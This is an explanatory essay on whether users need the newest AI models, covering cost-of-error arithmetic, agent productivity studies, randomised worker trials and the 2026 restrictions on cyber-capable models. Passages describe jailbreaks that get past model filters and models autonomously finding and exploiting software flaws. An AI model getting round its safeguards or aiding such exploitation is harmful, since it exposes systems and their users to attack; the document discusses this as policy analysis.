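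*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional tasks, applied the same formula to real data. Experts needed an average of 404 minutes for each task in the sample, at a cost of $361, while reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes, or $86. OpenAI's GPT-4o cost about one-eleventh as much per run as GPT-5, but experts preferred its work to a human professional's only 12.5 per cent of the time, against 39 per cent for GPT-5. If a user kept trying until the result was good enough, each task would cost about $220 with GPT-5 and about $680 with GPT-4o, which is more than an expert working without AI would cost. Both models are now old, and the standard was high, because much of the work judged worse than a professional's was still usable.

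The formula assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. In practice, a model that fails once may keep failing for the same reason, and the user then does the job by hand. In the invented example, the stronger model costs 90 cents more and fails 15 percentage points less often, so it saves money if a failure costs more than $6, or nine minutes of work at $40 an hour. For any job that takes longer than that by hand, the stronger model is cheaper overall, even when checking takes only a minute.

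In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) put a dollar price on each mistake and each minute of waiting. On hard mathematics questions, reasoning models were the better choice once a mistake cost more than one cent, if waiting cost nothing. When waiting was priced at $10 a minute, that threshold rose to $10 per mistake. They conclude that people who automate meaningful work should typically use the most powerful model available, since errors are likely to cost far more than tokens.

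Checking time also depends on the model, because it makes sense to spend longer on work that is more likely to be wrong. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which the chance of having found an error rises steadily with time. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and undoing the damage from a missed one takes ten hours. With the error rates above, the best policy would be to check the cheap model's work for about 16 minutes and the stronger model's for about nine. The seven minutes saved are worth about $4.60, five times the difference in model cost.

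On this account, a better model makes the work faster but leaves the same share of errors in it, a little under 1 per cent in the example, because the user checks less. This holds until the model is so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile. The exact result depends on how quickly people find errors, and Lijo reports that it changes under other assumptions. With *GDPval*'s review times, a model as fast as GPT-5 could speed up the work at most 3.6-fold even if it never made a mistake, because someone would still read everything it produced.

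Users can escape that limit by not checking, but a newer model could then do harm. Lijo told an AI reviewer that the system drafting some financial briefs made errors a tenth as often as it really did. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5 per cent of briefs instead of none. No people took part, but the accountant could easily make the same mistake after reading a glowing launch announcement. She would need 352 drafts in a row without an error to establish with 95 per cent confidence that a model's error rate was low enough to stop checking, and a newer model would probably be out before she finished.

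### Work that people attempt only with better tools

A further argument for the newest models is that they change which jobs people attempt, so a list of today's tasks understates their value. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this argument by comparing a conversational assistant, which answers questions, with an agent, which carries out a whole task. The assistant takes little effort to start using, but the person has to do each step. The agent takes longer to brief and its work takes longer to check, but each extra step requires very little effort from the person. The agent becomes the better choice once the number of steps exceeds the extra fixed effort it requires divided by the effort it saves per step.

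Suppose the accountant spends five minutes questioning an assistant, then ten minutes on each step she does herself. With an agent, she spends 30 minutes on briefing and checking, plus one minute per step. The two take equal time at about 2.8 steps, so the assistant is faster for a quick lookup and the agent for almost anything longer. A cash-flow forecast with 60 steps would take her 605 minutes with the assistant and 90 with the agent. If she has only eight spare hours a month, she can't fit the forecast in without the agent, so she never attempts it and a survey of her work would miss it.

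In the model, a person picks the most valuable set of tasks that fits within a budget. The main prediction, from Yang's abstract for a July 2026 talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, is that access to an agent widens the set of tasks that fit within the budget and never reduces the value a person gets. *The Agent Frontier* (2026), an interactive version of the model, reproduces an illustrative example in which the surplus of value over cost rises from 33 to 253. The prediction is close to true by construction, since someone who chooses well can always ignore an extra option. It is not very informative about people who choose badly or accept a forecast with a mistake in it.

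Yang, who works at the AI company Perplexity, and colleagues studied people who used both the company's assistant, Search, and its agent, Computer, between February and May 2026. Yang reports that 23 per cent of requests to Computer included a work activity that these users never attempted in Search. Buteau reports in *agents change work by lowering the cost of execution* that requests to Computer also crossed into other occupations more often, and that half of them asked it to create something, compared with about a quarter for Search.

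An activity that is new to Search may not be new to the person, who could have been doing it by hand or in other software. Yang acknowledges that the data cover only Perplexity's products and that the early users were unusually comfortable with AI. The larger problem for the debate over access is that the study compares an agent with an assistant, not a frontier model with a cheap one. Some of the new work may depend on the software that lets a model browse, write files and use other programs, and a cheaper model can run inside such software too. A stronger model should still help, because small differences in reliability compound over many steps and better work takes less time to check, but the study can't show how much.

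Eric Bradlow's remark to Gerut about the 100 different things he now asks of AI shows that his demand grew as the technology improved. But it has the same gap, because he did not say that the new requests needed the newest model, and falling prices alone would lead people to ask for more. He is also a vice dean for AI and analytics, so he does not represent the average user well.

### Which new uses reach ordinary people, and for how long

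Many of the things people asked Computer to do were ordinary. Buteau reports that in a sample of 100,000 requests, research and analysis made up 25.8 per cent and creating documents and other materials made up 18.6 per cent. Ordinary users may gain most on tasks outside their own trade. A programmer could build a page where clients upload receipts with a cheap model and some patience, but an accountant who can't program may need a model that gets it right without her help.

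She is also less able than a programmer to check the result. Yang expects agents to be most useful for work that is hard to produce but fairly easy to verify, and the upload page only partly fits that description. She can see whether a receipt arrives, but not whether the page exposes her clients' bank details to strangers. For work like this, she benefits more than a programmer would from the stronger model's lower error rate and from a second opinion from someone who knows the field.

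In the Token Intelligence Show's *Should you worry about using the latest AI model?*, co-host Eric argues that a very skilled user can do more with a weaker model than a careless user can with the latest one. His co-host John replies that people who always pick the cheapest model never learn what has become possible. They agree on building skills with mid-tier models and experimenting with the newest ones to find their limits. If that is right, most people need the newest models only occasionally, and many could learn a new use from someone else and copy it later on a cheaper model.

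They would not have to wait long for any particular use. Erol and colleagues found that the cost of a correct answer to complex quantitative problems roughly halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. Open-weight models are also only a few months behind the best publicly available models. The upload page that needs Fable 5.2 today will probably need only a free model by the summer of 2027.

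By then, however, the newest models will do something else that cheap models can't yet do. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a new use appears every three months, each worth $50 a month to the accountant after she has paid for the model, and that cheap models take four months to catch up. Waiting costs her $200 per use, or about $67 a month on average, for as long as this pace continues. If catching up takes eight months, as it may on unfamiliar work, the loss doubles. A person who finds one new use every two years would lose about $8 a month with a four-month wait.

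A few uses continue to need the newest models because their value depends on having a better model than somebody else. A company looking for weaknesses in its own software, for example, has to find them before an attacker with a newer model does. An accountant's forecast, by contrast, is just as useful to her client if every other firm can produce one.

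## The dispute over holding the newest models back

In 2026, cybersecurity was the main field in which developers kept frontier models from general sale. Defenders in this field need models at least as good as their attackers'. Supporters of such restrictions think wide release brings most users a small gain but exposes everyone to a harm that could be huge and permanent, while a few months' delay lets defenders prepare. Supporters of wide access think the added danger is often smaller than it sounds, and that restriction leaves a few companies and one government in control of a powerful technology.

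### Restricted releases in 2026

Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February, according to a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). The class is named after Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April but did not release to the public. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) described the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to release models of that class widely once it had filters that could block their most dangerous outputs.

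OpenAI began with wider access. In April it offered a security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to thousands of developers, Neowin reports. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published on 7 May, set out three levels of access. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got a version that refused fewer requests, for work such as analysing malware and checking that a patch works. A limited group responsible for critical infrastructure could try GPT-5.5-Cyber, which would also help with authorised attempts to break into a system. OpenAI had trained it mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

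In April, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research. It offers the model to qualified customers such as the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. Applicants must do legitimate research aimed at improving human health and have strong security controls, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* states that buying a subscription does not include access.

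On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It wrote that general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Seven days later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and called the model's safeguards robust enough. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but part of the explanation seems to be that Anthropic released the model sooner by accepting less precise filters. It had said that the difficulty was making filters both strong and precise, and at the launch it admitted that Fable 5's were stricter than ideal.

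On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. DW reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

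In August the two companies reversed positions, which Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called "a bit of a script flip". OpenAI added safety practices after finding that its upcoming model, Astra, might pose critical cybersecurity risks, while Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards it had laid out. By 30 November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said the company's misuse filters "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The pause lasts until the filters improve, and customers keep the models they already have. The pause is separate from Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model until January.

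From April to June, and again in November, Anthropic withheld whole models, so the accountant could not have used them even for a cash-flow forecast. Between those periods, it mostly withheld permission for certain uses. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model; the public version differs in its safeguards. An accountant loses much less when certain uses are restricted than when the whole model is withheld.

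### Small gains for users and large harms for others

The case for delay starts with who is harmed when a model is misused. An accountant deciding whether to buy a model compares its price with what it does for her. If a criminal uses the same model to shut down a hospital, this harms patients, whom neither she nor the developer took into account. If the model's release were delayed, her loss might be too small to notice.

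One reply is that courts can make developers pay for harm, which would give them a reason to be careful without a ban. Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but he doesn't think liability is enough by itself. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, agrees with him on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). A company also can't pay more than it has. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That would cover the damage from almost any cyberattack, but not from a pandemic like COVID-19, which cost the world trillions.

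The other reply is that the benefits reach people who never pay for the model. If a biologist uses a frontier model to find a drug, most of the gain goes to patients. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had helped its own protein designers speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, but Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to an older model. Vetted access is meant to restore such gains to the people who can use them. But in June Anthropic planned to admit only a small number of researchers, and a capable scientist outside a recognised organisation may struggle to qualify anywhere.

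Supporters of delay also point out that some releases cannot be undone. This is a good argument against publishing a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. It is a weaker argument against selling access to a model that runs on the developer's own computers. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 within about a day of the government's order, so a developer that discovers a danger can shut off access quickly. But it cannot take back what users have already learned, which may be all that matters if they learned how to make a virus.

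Developers had also promised to stop at certain points. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argued in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that models were approaching the risk thresholds that companies had set for themselves, and that people would have to learn to refuse some releases. A threshold has little use if developers release every model that reaches it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", and that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers build and safeguard their models. On that view, a delay is worthwhile if the developer uses the time to make the model safer.

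### How much time defenders gain

During a head start, a defender uses the new model to find a flaw, confirms that it is real, writes a fix and gets users to install it. If the defender finishes all four steps before attackers have an equally strong model, the flaw is gone when the attackers look for it.

Project Glasswing produced good evidence for the first step. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The maintainers have patched both. Willison (2026) accepted the restriction on these grounds in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. He is an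 independent programmer who gains nothing obvious from a rule that keeps him from using the model.

Verifying, disclosing and patching flaws takes longer than finding them. By 2 June, about eight weeks after the launch, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said that these later steps had become the bottleneck. If maintainers could deal with 500 a week, a rate invented for illustration, clearing 10,000 would take 20 weeks, and they would have fixed fewer than half by the time Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June. Even after a patch is released, the flaw remains on the computer of a small business that never installs updates. A head start of this length therefore helps a good deal but leaves many systems unpatched, and the filters on the public version have to protect those.

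Coverage is also a problem. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced security tools, but by June about 200 organisations had them, roughly one in a thousand at most. That share understates the protection, because the partners maintain code that others depend on, and a single fix to Linux protects every server that installs it. But giving the tools to large software companies doesn't help a regional hospital secure its own badly written booking system.

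How long Anthropic's lead lasted depends on which rival model is counted. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that tests found GPT-5.5 nearly as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting bugs. From then on, keeping this ability from attackers depended as much on OpenAI's safeguards as on Anthropic's restraint. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. By October, it said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. That was about six months after the April announcement and eight months after Anthropic first had the capability.

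Holding a model back for a few months helps defenders much less in biology than in software. A maintainer can fix a piece of code in days and copy the fix at almost no cost, but no one can fix the human immune system that way. Leicht, in *Cut Off*, an essay on who will have access to frontier AI, recommends screening the manufacture of proteins and making societies more resilient, and both would take longer than the four months that Anthropic withheld its Mythos-class models from the public. Someone who thinks that AI could help create an epidemic therefore has reason to want a restriction that lasts for years, at least on dangerous biological requests. The argument that a delay gives defenders time to prepare does not by itself support such a long restriction.

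### The marginal risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a six-step method for deciding whether releasing a model adds any danger. The paper was about models with published weights, but the method works for any release. It concluded that there was too little research to establish how much open models added to several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons.

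The right-hand column illustrates each step with the June dispute over Fable 5, based on Anthropic's account. The government apparently feared that someone had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's filters.

| Step | What it requires | The June case, as Anthropic described it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Say who might do what with the model | Someone gets past the filters by asking Fable 5 to read code and fix its flaws |
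| 2. Existing risk | Estimate what they could do without it | GPT-5.5 and other public models can find the same flaws |
| 3. Existing defences | List what already limits the harm | Security teams use the same ability every day to protect systems |
| 4. Marginal risk | Show what the model adds | A few minor flaws that people already knew about |
| 5. Ease of defence | Judge how hard the addition is to counter | Anthropic stores traffic for 30 days to detect and stop attacks |
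| 6. Uncertainty | State the assumptions and what could be wrong | Someone will probably find a much broader jailbreak eventually |

On this account, the marginal risk was close to zero. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. The government gave no details in its letter and may have known something the company did not.

In April the same company had treated a similar capability as too dangerous to sell. The two decisions may be consistent, because GPT-5.5 came out in between and changed the baseline, but they expose a weakness in the method. The first developer to release a dangerous capability adds most of the risk, and every later one can truthfully say that it adds little. If the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack is 1 per cent, and each of ten releases raises it by a tenth of a percentage point, each release adds only $10 million a year in expected harm and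 might pass the test. Together, the ten releases double the chance of an attack and add $100 million a year. A regulator could avoid this by also comparing each new model with those available on a fixed date in the past, although it may be unable to do anything about the models already released.

### Open models and the burden of proof

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in August 2025, argues that developers should be allowed to publish the weights of even the most capable models. Its main principle is that governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only when strong evidence shows a risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. Many parties besides the developer can help reduce such risks. For example, banks can block suspicious payments, and firms that sell fertiliser or synthetic DNA can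 check their customers.

Later evidence has weakened the commentary's claim that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". Eight months later, Mythos Preview was finding serious flaws in every major operating system, nearly all without human help. The principle could still hold, since it allows restriction when the evidence is good enough, but it works less well for harms that can't be undone. If the only convincing evidence that a model can help start an epidemic is an actual epidemic, restrictions that depend on that evidence will come too late. Tests before release can supply some of the missing evidence, and AI Frontiers would accept a requirement for developers to get outside evaluations and explain their decision to release.

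The commentary also makes a good argument about control. Companies that can only rent a model depend on its owner, which the commentary calls "digital feudalism". With the weights, an outside expert can examine a model for hidden faults or adapt it to a local language. By the time of writing, developers had shared more than 140,000 adapted versions of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. An accountant could run such a model without sending her clients' records to anyone. But this privacy conflicts with safety monitoring. Since June, Anthropic has required business customers of its Mythos-class models to let it keep their traffic for 30 days, and has acknowledged that this is a real drawback.

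The AI Frontiers commentary concedes that users can strip the safeguards from an open model, sometimes easily. Some benefits of open models don't require the newest one. An open-weight model that trails the newest models by three to five months can still protect an accountant's files, and outsiders can still examine it. A short delay in releasing the weights would preserve most of what the commentary values, as long as the weights were then released.

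### Users and countries that lose access

Leicht doubts that it would. He expects access to new models to widen in stages. US security agencies would get a model first, then trusted defenders, mostly American firms, and then companies that pass strict identity checks. Everyone else would get it a few months after development, but only through limited products and with too few tokens to use it well. They would get unrestricted use only once the next model was already going through the same stages.

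He attributes this to three pressures. Developers fear misuse and distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on their model's answers. Computing power is scarce, so each new user takes capacity from another, unlike with ordinary software. And the US government, once it controls access, may use that control to win trade or diplomatic concessions.

The events of 2026 bear him out on the third more than on the second. The June order cut off foreign users without warning, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called it unprecedented. When access returned, Fortune (2026) reported, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. A firm in Lyon that had built its software on Fable 5 lost it for almost three weeks, and has reason to wonder when that might happen again.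 (So did a firm in Ohio, since Anthropic had to disable the model for everyone.)

Leicht also predicted that successors to Mythos would cost more. Instead, Anthropic's price per million output tokens fell by about two-thirds in seven months, from $125 for Mythos Preview to $50 for Mythos 5 and $40 for Mythos 5.2. Computing power was still scarce. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to remove the model from subscription plans after two weeks, because it couldn't predict demand, and to restore it when capacity allowed. The accountant can buy the newest model now, but a developer short of chips might later give a bank priority over her.

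A supporter of restriction can reply that countries without the newest models still have good free ones. Leicht answers that a good model is not enough against an opponent with a better one. If thieves have a better model than a Brazilian bank, it hardly helps the bank that its own would have been the best in the world a few months ago. Most of an accountant's work does not involve an opponent.

His remedies would reduce the need for restrictions or the harm they do, without asking developers to ignore the danger. Governments could make their societies harder to attack and build more data centres. American allies could offer cheap energy to American companies that build data centres there, in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. If a company broke the agreement, the host country would cut the power, leaving the company with an expensive building it couldn't use. That risk would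 give the company a reason to lobby Washington against the next cut-off of access to models. A poor country with little energy to offer could not make such a bargain.

Holding a model back also concentrates power in the developer, which may keep using it when nobody else can. If the model speeds up the developer's own research, a delay meant to protect the public widens the developer's lead. Anthropic has taken some voluntary steps against this, which it can reverse. Amodei says the company limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its controls, and that it will try waiting two weeks before using new models to train their successors.

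Governments have similar temptations. Leicht imagines that the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, would want to know which flaws a new model is about to reveal so that it could exploit them before anyone fixes them. Wide release would remove that advantage, but only by revealing the same flaws to criminals. An alternative is to let someone else decide. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run large security projects like Glasswing. The company also accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the law to require a fair and transparent procedure, which the June order lacked.

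### Safety claims and commercial interests

In 2019, OpenAI advertised how well its model GPT-2 could write but withheld it as too dangerous. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's launch to that episode. The world adjusted to GPT-2's more capable successors, and the fears now look exaggerated. A company that calls its product too powerful to sell gets a lot of publicity, and a company short of computing power loses less by limiting its customers. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its latest delay in November, 11 days after its stock market debut, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

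A developer can also have both safety and commercial motives for a single measure. Fable 5's filters screen for hacking, dangerous biology and attempts at distillation. Anthropic's safety reason for screening for distillation is that a rival could release a copy without safeguards. The same filter also protects Anthropic's revenue. Leicht notes that a developer could hardly recover its costs if competitors copied each model within six months.

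Amodei replied to his critics that by holding Mythos-class models back until June, Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is believable, since Anthropic had a model comparable to GPT-5.5 in February, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, but thinks the company sometimes does the right thing when that hurts its own interests, and sometimes doesn't.

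Advocates of open release have interests too. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz says that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, supports open models partly because Nvidia makes the chips they run on. Checking claims is therefore more useful than checking motives. Nobody could verify in 2019 that GPT-2 would flood the world with disinformation, but in 2026 the maintainers of OpenBSD could examine the flaw that Mythos Preview had found, and they fixed it. That is good evidence that the danger was real, though it doesn't show how long Anthropic should have waited.

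### The combined argument and its gap

Very few people seem to make the full argument that the newest models should be restricted because ordinary users would lose little and the public would be safer. Newman and colleagues base their case on the danger, and Willison's rests on the needs of defenders. Neither depends on how much ordinary users gain. Watkins and others recommend cheap models, but as advice on spending. Leicht disputes that competing countries and firms would lose little if the newest models were restricted.

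Developers make a narrower claim, that most customers lose little when the company restricts a few dangerous uses. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said that more than 95 per cent of sessions never triggered a fallback and that in those sessions the public got essentially the full ability of Mythos 5. OpenAI told security teams that the middle of its three levels would handle most of their work. This claim is easier to defend than the claim that most customers lose little without the model.

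The broader argument may be rare because its two claims are in tension. If a new model is barely better than a cheap one at honest work, it is not obvious why it should be much better at crime. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning, which also helps with other work. Both claims can hold only if the newest models improve most on long and difficult tasks, and if most dangerous tasks are long and difficult while most everyday tasks are not. Anthropic says that Fable 5's lead over its other models does grow with the length and complexity of the task.

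But many valuable tasks are also long and difficult. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months. So the combined argument may well hold for an accountant who drafts emails but not for software engineers.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is factual, and evidence could narrow it. The case for delay depends on a new model giving an attacker substantially more help than the best free one does. If careful tests found no difference, withholding the model would protect nobody. A large difference in hacking or biology would make unrestricted access to those abilities much harder to defend, even for someone who dislikes giving companies the power to choose their customers.

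A delay protects people if defenders can repair the important weaknesses before somebody else releases a similar model without safeguards. A Chinese developer took about eight months to come close to Mythos at exploiting software flaws, but nobody has published a comparable figure for how long it takes to fix the flaws and get the fixes installed. Biology would need a separate estimate, which would probably be much longer.

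The two sides also expect different losses from restriction. A four-month wait is a nuisance if better models save ordinary workers an hour a month, but a serious loss if they let people do work they couldn't do before. Filters could ease the tradeoff by blocking dangerous requests and letting the rest through. How much they help depends on how often they wrongly block users such as biology students and how often they fail to stop criminals.

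It is also uncertain whether restrictions end when the reason for them does. Anthropic withheld Mythos-class models from the public for four months, and the US government lifted its order after 18 days. Neither restriction became permanent, which is some evidence against Leicht's forecast. Anthropic's November pause has no fixed end, and Anthropic, which wants to resume sales, will itself judge whether its filters are good enough.

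## What trials with workers and learners show about better models

An experiment could measure whether a better model saves an ordinary worker one hour a month or ten, but most experiments on AI at work compare people who have AI with people who don't. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces et al., 2026), 1,174 adults worked on a business problem with or without an AI assistant. AI improved results for everyone, and most for people with less education. This comparison measures the total value of an assistant, not what Claude Fable 5.2 would add for an accountant who already has a cheap model.

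Subtracting one trial's result from another's doesn't reliably show how much a newer model adds. If an early model saved people 20 per cent of their time in one trial and a newer model saved 40 per cent in another, the gap might come from the models or from differences in tasks, workers or pay.

Comparing people who already use different models is no better, because they chose those models. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, looked at 8,686 code changes that developers had labelled as made with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.8. Overall, the developers' projects accepted the older model's changes more often, by 2.6 percentage points. When Hua compared only changes by the same developer to the same project, the gap shrank to 0.9 points, which chance could explain. Much of the older model's apparent lead came from who was using it. Assigning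 models at random removes this problem, because each group then gets a similar mix of fast, slow, careful and careless people, and any remaining difference comes from the models or from chance.

### Merali's trial of 13 models

Few trials randomly assign people to different AI models. The most relevant one for office work is *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, by the Yale economist Merali (2025). It recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through an online research platform. Screening removed about 90 per cent of applicants, and 79 per cent of those who remained had at least three years' experience. Each person was randomly assigned to work alone or with one of 13 models. Participants were given tasks from their own profession, which took about 26 minutes on average. One task was to work out which of four checkout pages sold best, and another was to plan a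 skincare company's response to a viral complaint. Each task paid $15, or $30 if an expert in the field rated the work at least 5 out of 7.

Having any of the models raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91, after adjustment for profession and task. Earnings per minute, including bonuses, rose by 146 per cent, but the average time fell by only about two minutes out of 27, a difference that chance could explain. Both results can be true because a few very fast workers can greatly raise average earnings per minute. Suppose two people each take 25 minutes over a $15 task without AI, while with AI one takes five minutes and the other 40. Their average time falls by only 10 per cent, but their average earnings per minute nearly triple.

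The differences between the models matter more for the debate over access. Merali estimates that each year of model progress cut the time for a task by about 8 per cent, or two minutes on a 25-minute task. He also found that ten times as much training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, cut the time by 6.3 per cent.

Both estimates are weaker than they look. Merali got the yearly figure by fitting a line to everyone's task times against the release date of the model they used, placing people without AI at November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The slope therefore mixes the effect of better models with the effect of having any model. If every model cut a 30-minute task to 27 minutes, the line would still slope downwards. The same method makes grades on the analytical tasks appear to rise by 0.38 points a year, although grades did not rise with compute among people who had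 AI.

The compute estimate avoids this problem because it includes only people who had a model. But it covers just 316 people, or about 24 per model, and the data are consistent with anything from a 16 per cent cut in time to a 6 per cent increase. Better models probably saved some time, but the trial can't rule out that they saved none. Merali's projection that better models could raise US productivity by about 20 per cent over a decade assumes that the 8 per cent figure will continue to hold, so it is at least as uncertain as that figure.

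### Why better models did not produce better work

Merali also had models do the analytical tasks alone, and experts graded the answers by the same standard. The models' grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models reached about 6. People working alone averaged 3.52 on these tasks, and people with AI averaged 4.34, whether they had a weak model or a strong one.

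People therefore raised the weakest models' answers from about 3.5 to 4.3 and lowered the strongest models' answers from between 5 and 6 to the same 4.3. Merali concludes that users "effectively cap" what the best models can deliver. He suggests that users stop once the work seems good enough. He also suggests that they can improve a draft only if it is not much better than their own work, and that their edits pull a much better draft back towards their own level.

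Many workers may not have been able to tell that the strongest model's answer was better than their edited version. This seems more likely than that they stopped at "good enough", since handing in the model's answer unchanged would probably have earned them the bonus, which started at a grade of 5. They may also have started with worse drafts, because a vague request, or a request for help with one paragraph, gets less from a model than a researcher's full brief. The trial doesn't separate these explanations. Better instructions would help with vague requests, but a worker who can't recognise a good answer needs some reason to trust the model.

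Other research also suggests that the user can limit how much AI helps. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises an analysis of 106 experiments on people working with various kinds of AI. Where the person was better than the AI, the pair did better than the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results spread). Where the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. On average, pairs still did better than people without AI. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), a randomised trial of self-study, found that the gain from AI depended on how well people could draw out, filter and check its answers. People who lacked this skill gained little or even did worse with AI. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict the gain.

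If this is right, a stronger model may not improve the letters and forecasts the accountant sends to clients as long as she rewrites every draft. They would improve only if she left more of the model's work unchanged, which is risky unless she has good reason to trust it.

### Translators gained in quality as well as speed

Merali got a different result for quality in an earlier trial, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), which has the same main title as the later paper. In the earlier trial, 300 professional translators did 1,800 short tasks from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text without help and then five more, either alone or with one of 13 models. Three experienced translators graded each text.

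| | Translation trial, 2024 | Office trial, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a task | 10 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Grade needed for a bonus | 6 out of 7 | 5 out of 7 |
| Change in time with ten times the compute | 12.3% less | 6.3% less, which chance could explain |
| Change in grade with ten times the compute | 0.25 points higher | None on analytical tasks |

The translation estimates are the more reliable of the two, because they compare only people who had a model and use data from nearly 1,400 tasks. The models' compute varied just over a hundredfold, so moving from the weakest to the strongest would cut the time by about 23 per cent.

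The gains varied widely between translators. Merali split them by how long they took over the first text, which everyone did without AI. Ten times the compute cut the time by 21.1 per cent for the slower half and by 4.9 per cent for the faster half. He calls these groups low-skilled and high-skilled, although a slow translator may simply be careful. Either way, some people can gain a lot even when the average gain is small, and those who find the work hardest may lose most from a restriction.

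Chance may explain part of the disagreement about quality. The office result comes from only 167 pieces of analytical work done with AI, and it is consistent with a gain of up to 0.27 points for each tenfold increase in compute. That range just includes the translators' gain of 0.25 but is well below the half-point gain the models showed when working alone. The office workers therefore lost most of the improvement, though perhaps not all of it.

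There are also good reasons to expect a real difference. Translators can check each sentence against the original in two languages they know well, so they can recognise a better draft and keep it. A manager judging a plan for winning back a client has nothing similar to check it against. The translation models may also have been weaker relative to the people using them. In the office trial, even the weakest models did about as well alone as people did. Some of the 2024 models probably translated into Hindi or Arabic worse than a professional, and when a model is worse than the person using it, a better one gives that person more to build on. This is a guess, because Merali doesn't report how well the translation models did alone. The translators also needed a score of 6 to earn their bonus, which gave them more reason to polish their work.

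### Short tasks and text-only chatbots

Both trials used older models, which have since been replaced. Participants could use them only as text chatbots, on tasks that lasted minutes. The trials therefore provide little evidence about work that takes days, or about models that can open files and use other programs.

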